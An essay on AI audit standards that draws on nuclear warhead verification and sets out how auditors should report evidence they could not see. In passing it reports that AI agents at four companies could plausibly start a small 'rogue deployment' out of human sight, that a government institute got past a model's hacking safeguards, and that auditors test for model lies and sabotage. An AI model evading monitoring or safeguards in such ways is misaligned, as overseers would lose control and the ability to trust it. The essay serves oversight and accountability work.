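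An information barrier is a device that measures a warhead's radiation, analyses it internally and shows only a green or red light. The warhead's owner worries that the device secretly records the design, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green every time.

To overcome this, the two sides can design the device together from simple parts and build, say, ten identical copies. They test the copies on known objects, including fakes. The inspector then picks one copy at random to use on the warhead and takes the other nine apart. If the owner rigged one copy, the inspector would have only a one in ten chance of picking it, and would otherwise take it apart and might find the change. The owner keeps the copy that measured the warhead, so any data left in it stays in the country. This works only if the inspector can recognise a rigged part, which is much easier with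 a simple circuit than with a modern computer chip.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a way to check a warhead without measuring anything secret. The owner secretly preloads sets of radiation detectors so that a real warhead would bring every detector to the same total. A real warhead therefore produces a uniform image, while a fake produces a visible pattern. To stop the owner from preloading a false pattern, the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on a reference warhead and which to use on the warhead under test.

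Comparisons with the reference warhead are useful only if that warhead is real. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests having inspectors arrive unannounced at a launch site and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that a country is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on for deterrence.

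AI auditors could use the same method. An auditor could choose, without warning, a server that is answering paying customers and have the developer compute the fingerprint of its model weights under observation. The auditor could then compare this with the fingerprint of the model that passed the safety tests. A developer would have little reason to serve a decoy model to all its customers.

A barrier could also sit between an auditor and a classified test, and reveal only whether the model scored below a threshold. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a similar barrier for data centres, with simple devices that control what leaves the site, backed by guards and inspections. As with the NSA's one-paragraph pass, the auditor couldn't tell how far below the threshold the model scored. The agency would also have to limit how many thresholds the auditor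 could check, because seven well-chosen ones are enough to find any whole-number score from 0 to 100.

### What all four methods leave unchecked

A developer that wanted to mislead its auditor could do so in several ways, and the methods catch only some of them.

| What the developer does | Would the methods reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Rewrites a bad test report | Yes, if it had already committed to the report |
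| Reports a score the model didn't get | Yes, if the test ran in an enclave or came with a zero-knowledge proof |
| Runs many tests and shows only the best | No, unless the auditor learns of the others elsewhere |
| Chooses a test that misses the danger | No |
| Tests a safer model than the one it sells | Only if someone also checks the model in use |

Selective reporting already happens. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite research showing that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and then published the top scorer. Even if an enclave had certified all 27 scores as genuine, the published score would have been just as misleading. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could prove a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. That would reveal missed tests, but not extra tests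 run on other machines.

An auditor can't use these methods to determine whether a test was the right one. In the Google trial, AVERI's prompts covered dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so even a perfect score would have shown little about whether the model hides its abilities. Someone who understands the danger has to judge the questions, and if the questions are secret, the auditor may have to leave that judgement to the people who wrote them.

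A proof about one set of weights also doesn't establish which model customers are using. *NanoZK* (2026) requires the person checking a proof to compare the committed weights with the model's announced identity, but the developer is the one who announces it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing enclave test results in a public register so that users could verify the model they are talking to. That check would also have to cover the filters around the model.

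Finally, the holder has to agree to take part. In OpenMined's early trials, the model's owner could refuse any question. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) argue that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for keeping researchers out, and that legislators could compel companies that refuse. A trial on GPT-2 was not enough to support that conclusion, which is still too strong for the largest models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

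A developer can commit to a test log by publishing its cryptographic fingerprint, which takes a few minutes and doesn't reveal the log's contents. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a weak reason to refuse. An intelligence agency may have a stronger reason, because even a fingerprint reveals that a file exists.

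## What should an AI audit standard require, and how should a report state what was not seen?

An AI audit standard should bar auditors from giving a clean conclusion on a critical safety claim supported only by someone's word. It should also require them to report what evidence they asked for and didn't get. The proposals published so far mostly cover how much auditors should see and how much they may publish, with less on what should happen after a refusal and very little on classified evidence.

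### What the proposals ask for

Brundage and colleagues propose matching an auditor's access to the level of assurance the audit aims for. Presumably a developer that withheld too much would get a lower level of assurance rather than fail the audit. They suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system summarise it for them. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse if any of them stopped being true. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would supervise the auditors, and standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

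METR proposed three kinds of assessment in 2026. The first would examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding worse misbehaviour. The second would examine whether the developer's own AI agents could do serious harm undetected. The third would measure how much AI speeds up the developer's research. According to Mother Jones, METR wants outside experimenters to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee studying the same question.

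OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers tests of models, not whole audits. OpenAI wants a report to state the claim under test, the kind of tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, and the checks for distorted results. This is good advice for evidence the tester has. For example, if a model's score was still rising when the budget ran out, the report should call the score a lower bound. But OpenAI makes all these details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and doesn't ask the tester to say what was left out for those reasons. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in September OpenAI called for labs and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing starts.

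The evaluators' open letter of autumn 2026, which Tom's Guide reported, includes a rule against evaluators having other significant business with the labs. This rule could be hard to apply in a small field. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a standard would still need to specify whether an assessor must disclose such an offer.

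If a developer won't give more access, an auditor might ask for something else. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, using small neural networks as stand-ins for auditors. They varied the networks' size, their access to a model's internals and the number of queries they could make.

- In one task, the stand-in estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More questions and a larger stand-in helped more than deeper access.
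- In another, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to a different input as its answer to the auditor's question. Access to the internals was decisive for catching this.
- In the last, the stand-in had to recognise lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some access to the internals was crucial, while more questions and a larger stand-in helped modestly.

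So an auditor who trusts the developer can make up for some missing access by running more tests, but an auditor who suspects cheating probably can't. The first two tasks used small classifiers, and the results may not carry over to frontier models. Extra testing also works only for facts about a model that the auditor can query, so an auditor can't use it to learn what the NSA found in a classified test.

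These proposals agree that outside assessors need more access than a customer has and that reports should define what the assessor tested. They disagree about who should have final control over sensitive material. OpenAI would let the developer protect it, while Brundage and colleagues would let the board and sometimes regulators read the full report. Brundage and colleagues also come closest to addressing classified evidence, since they expect that audits at their highest level may require security clearances. But the proposals offer little guidance to an auditor who receives a one-paragraph letter from an intelligence agency.

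### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is probably the fullest test so far of how to publish findings that depend on several companies' secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. They also answered questionnaires about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast AI was progressing.

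METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its confidential information METR could disclose. METR then published a single report on the industry in May. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the project, says the published report is over 300 pages long. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one highly robust.

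The companies had no right to approve the industry report, which was a clear improvement on METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude. METR did that work under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and later asked people not to describe it as an audit.

In a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the 2026 report, METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Such a statement is easy to write and informative, but it covers only information that METR saw and then left out. If a company had refused to give METR a file, the statement would still have been true. A standard should require a similar statement about evidence the auditor asked for and never received.

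METR was candid that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and gave these reasons:

- Any company could leave without public notice, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if METR itself judged it highly relevant to the conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
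- METR depends on good relations with the companies, so it objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The companies also saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for future assessments.

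The right to leave silently seems the most damaging of these terms. Nobody has suggested that a fifth company took part and withdrew, but a reader of the report couldn't tell if one had. If companies tended to withdraw when the findings were bad, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is. Avoiding comparisons causes a milder version of the same problem, because readers can't identify a company whose monitoring is weaker than that of the other three.

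Later agreements have not consistently improved on these terms. After their summer exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, which METR had been free to do in some earlier work. As long as each contract sets its own rules, readers can't interpret an omission without knowing what the evaluator was allowed to disclose.

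### Four criteria for judging redactions

When Anthropic published its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions. METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions and judged the redactions by four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did the company remove, and how much? | Relatively little, mostly technical details about training and about differences between models |
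| Justification | Do the company's public reasons hold up? | Yes: the details could help people misuse AI or help competitors |
| Balance | Does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes: disclosure would have brought little benefit or done harm |
| Materiality | Do the redactions affect any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | Only estimates of computing power and some details about Opus 4.1 were material to METR's assessment |

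METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could tell which passages were complete. For material redactions, METR recommended a summary in place of the missing details, and Anthropic added one. An auditor can often get a company's lawyers to approve a summary when they would refuse to release the full figure.

The criteria would be easy to write into a standard. Materiality is probably the most useful to readers, because a page of deleted server names may matter less than one deleted number. Balance is the most open to abuse, because an auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to find the company's secrecy reasonable. A standard could reduce that risk by requiring the auditor to justify that judgement to a regulator who can read the full text.

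An auditor can't judge whether evidence is material without seeing it. When evidence is withheld, the auditor can only report who withheld it, what reason they gave and which claim depends on it.

### One audit, five claims

Suppose a developer releases version 4.2 of its model on 1 September, and its auditor reports on 30 November. The developer has made five claims.

| Claim | Evidence the auditor wanted | What the auditor used instead | Remaining doubt |
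|---|---|---|---|
| The public product blocks at least 99% of plain requests for help with nerve agents | The auditor's own test | No substitute needed | Expert attacks, and later changes to the filters |
| The model gives no serious help to someone designing a nuclear weapon | A government agency's classified results | A letter from the agency | What the agency tested, what it found and what would have worried it |
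| No one can copy the model's weights without two approvals | An inspection of the cloud host's controls | A SOC 2 report by the host's own auditor, and the developer's approval records | Security at a data centre that the report leaves out |
| The misuse monitor is running on a defence ministry's classified network | The network's settings and logs | The contract, and the software the developer delivered | Whether the ministry kept the monitor on |
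| No one on the safety team objected to the release | Minutes and messages | A signed statement and six interviews | Three people the auditor didn't reach, and deleted messages |

The auditor sends 3,000 requests about nerve agents to the public product, which blocks 2,988 of them, or 99.6%. Allowing for chance in the choice of requests, the true rate is probably between 99.3% and 99.8%, so the claim holds. The report could read: "We sent 3,000 plain requests to version 4.2 between 3 and 7 November, and it blocked 99.6%. The evidence supports the claim. We did not test whether experts could get round the filters."

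The last sentence of that wording matters because expert attacks can give a very different result. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards on hacking after only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not test whether the final version worked. A reader who knows this can see that they have to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix works.

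For the nuclear claim, the agency refuses to show its results because nobody on the audit team has a clearance, but it does send the auditor a letter. The auditor checks that the developer's filter for nuclear questions is on, but can't tell how much the model would help someone who got past it. The report could read: "We give no conclusion on this claim. The agency told us that it tested version 4.2 in July and did not object to its release. It did not show us its tests or results, or tell us what would have made it object." The developer shouldn't advertise this as "government-tested and independently audited", although both halves would be true.

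The company that hosts the weights has a SOC 2 report for the year to 30 September, and it confirms in writing that it has not changed its controls since. But the report uses the carve-out method, which excludes the controls at a data centre that the host rents from another company, and that company doesn't answer the auditor's letters. The developer's own records show two approvals for every copy of the weights. The auditor can give a qualified conclusion: "Except for possible weaknesses at one rented data centre, whose security we could not assess, the evidence supports the claim."

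The ministry refuses the auditor access to its network. The developer still has a copy of the software it delivered on 12 August, and the auditor confirms from this copy that the delivery included the monitor. The auditor writes, "The developer delivered the monitor with the model. The ministry refused us access to its network, so we give no conclusion on whether the monitor is running." The finding about delivery is worth reporting because it rules out one way the claim could be false, but it doesn't support the claim as the developer made it.

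Nobody took minutes at the release meeting, and the developer deleted the team's messages after 30 days, as it always does. The head of safety signs a statement that she asked all nine team members and none had objected. The auditor picks six of the nine at random, and each confirms privately that they did not object. If one of the nine had objected and would admit it when asked, the auditor would have a two-in-three chance of finding that person. As an earlier example showed, the signature adds only modest assurance. The report could read: "Except for what three team members and the deleted messages might show, the evidence supports the claim that no team member objected."

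### From five conclusions to one

One claim now has a clean conclusion, two have exceptions and two have no conclusion. Under ISA 705, the auditor's overall conclusion depends on whether the possible errors are pervasive, not on these counts. An AI auditor can't measure the missing evidence against total assets, but a workable substitute is to ask which other conclusions would no longer be supported if that evidence proved unfavorable.

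In this audit, none would. If the agency's secret results were alarming, the filters would still block 99.6% of plain requests about nerve agents, and the approval records for the weights would be no less reliable. The same is true of the ministry's network. So the gaps are serious but contained, and the auditor can give a qualified overall conclusion:

"The evidence supports the developer's claims about nerve agent requests, theft of the weights and the release decision, with the exceptions we describe. We give no conclusion on whether the model helps with nuclear weapons or whether its monitor runs on the ministry's network. We have not concluded that the model is safe."

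The final sentence limits the conclusion to the five claims. If the developer had instead hired the auditor to answer one broad question, whether the model could contribute to mass deaths, the nuclear gap would be fundamental to the answer, and the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion.

Several changes would turn the qualified conclusion into a disclaimer even with the same five claims:

- The developer refuses to sign that it has handed over every test of dangerous capabilities. The auditor then can't tell which claims the missing tests would contradict.
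- The weights serving customers don't match the weights the auditor examined, and the developer won't explain the difference. The evidence about version 4.2 may then concern a model that no customer uses.
- An engineer produces an email in which she objected to the release and the head of safety replied. The signed statement was therefore false. Unless it was an honest mistake, the auditor can no longer rely on the approval records or the copy of the delivered software, which came from the same company.

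Another classified test that the auditor couldn't see would have a smaller effect, leaving one more claim without a conclusion without affecting the rest. But a report with one clean conclusion and a dozen gaps shouldn't count as qualified either. A standard could set a limit, such as requiring a disclaimer whenever the auditor has no conclusion on more than half of the critical claims. If every claim here except the one about the meeting is critical, the auditor has no conclusion on two of four, and losing the host's report as well would require a disclaimer. Any such limit is arbitrary, but it would make it harder for a developer to find an auditor with a looser definition of "qualified".

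### Five candidate requirements

Before the work starts, the developer should list the evidence it can't or won't provide, who holds it, why it won't be provided and which claims depend on it. Certifiers of AI management systems already have to ask for something similar. With such a list, the auditor in the example would have known in September that the nuclear results were unavailable, and could have spent the time looking for someone with the clearance to read them. A developer can leave a damaging file off the list, so a director should sign the list and the auditor should compare it with what they find later. Readers of the report should also get the list, or at least a summary.

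Each refusal during the audit should come with a written explanation within a fixed time, perhaps five working days, identifying the file and whether it is withheld because of a law, a contract or the developer's own preference. The grounds for withholding that UA.News lists in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo could cover most files, so an auditor needs to know which one applies to each file and why a supervised reading wouldn't solve the problem. The board should see every refusal that affects a critical claim.

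If critical evidence is classified, the auditor should ask for a second reader who has a clearance, didn't run the test and doesn't work for the developer. The reader would answer a few fixed questions. Did the agency test this version? Were the safeguards off? Do the results support the developer's claim as worded? Does anything in the file cast doubt on the results? The auditor should get the agency to agree beforehand that the reader may give unfavorable answers as freely as favorable ones, because otherwise silence could hide a bad result. Neither the developer nor the auditor can force an agency to accept this, so the standard can only require them to ask and to publish the reply.

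A clean conclusion on a critical claim should require at least one piece of evidence that tests the claim itself and that the auditor, or a cleared reader, has examined. Some alternative procedures produce evidence as good as what the auditor first sought. For example, if a developer won't share its test results, the auditor can get direct evidence by rerunning the tests. Letters, signatures and interviews should not be enough on their own, because the auditor is relying on what somebody chose to say. The auditor and the developer should agree which claims are critical before the audit starts, when neither knows which ones will be hard to support.

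The auditor should publish a statement of limits, in its own words, next to the conclusions. For each gap, the statement should list what the auditor asked for, who refused and on what grounds, what the auditor did instead, and how the gap affects the conclusion. Where a file's existence is itself secret, the auditor could write that "the law prevented us from seeing some evidence relevant to this claim". The developer should also announce each audit when it begins and say so if it ends early. The developer could then keep its reasons for ending an audit private without hiding that the audit had ended.

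The statement of limits and the announcement are the easiest requirements to meet, and a developer could accept both immediately. Requiring a reader with security clearance would help most with classified evidence, but it will take the longest because it depends on governments.

### Objections

Some developers will object to the cost. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who thinks evaluators lack a viable business model. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Donations on that scale can support a few evaluators, but perhaps not yearly audits of every large developer.

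But most of the five requirements add little to the cost of an audit. A list, a set of written reasons and a statement of limits might take a few days of work in an engagement that Brundage and colleagues price at $300,000 or more. Getting direct evidence for every critical claim could cost much more. A developer can lower that cost by making fewer claims, and it would lose nothing by dropping those it can't support.

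Leaks are a more serious worry. A published list of missing evidence could show a spy where to look, and evaluators are themselves attractive targets. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

An auditor can read evidence without taking it away. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, the company accompanied the two outside researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. They still had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and they wrote a detailed report. OpenAI's ban on independently disclosing its redactions is harder to justify as protection against leaks, because knowing that a company removed two paragraphs about training seldom helps a competitor. To avoid helping spies, the public list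 can name kinds of evidence instead of files and locations.

Developers might decline audits with strict rules. This objection is strongest now, because almost all such work is voluntary outside Illinois's future law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends third-party assessments only "where appropriate". METR offered the silent exit partly to keep good relations with companies, and nobody knows whether stricter terms would have brought it two participants instead of four.

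A standard could let a developer choose a weaker audit as long as the auditor discloses this plainly in the report. A developer that refuses to provide direct evidence for critical claims would still get a published report, but with disclaimers in place of conclusions about those claims. Customers could then take this into account when comparing the developer with a competitor whose report has conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audit requirements in public procurement, with especially strong ones for health and defence. A ministry that buys a model for a classified network could make an audit a condition of the contract and let an auditor with security clearance see how the model runs there.

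Finally, disclaimers may become so routine that readers stop noticing them. Evaluation is a young science, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure test results mean much outside the settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). If auditors treated every such doubt as a scope limitation, no model would get a clean conclusion.

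As in US financial auditing, auditors should not treat doubt about the future as missing evidence, but should include it in the description of the method. Even so, every American developer might receive the same disclaimer about nuclear weapons year after year. Auditors could put gaps that affect the whole industry in a separate section from gaps caused by the developer, so that readers who skip the familiar disclaimers still see the developer's own gaps. The nuclear disclaimer would do little to help customers choose a developer, but it would remind Congress every year that only the government has seen the evidence.
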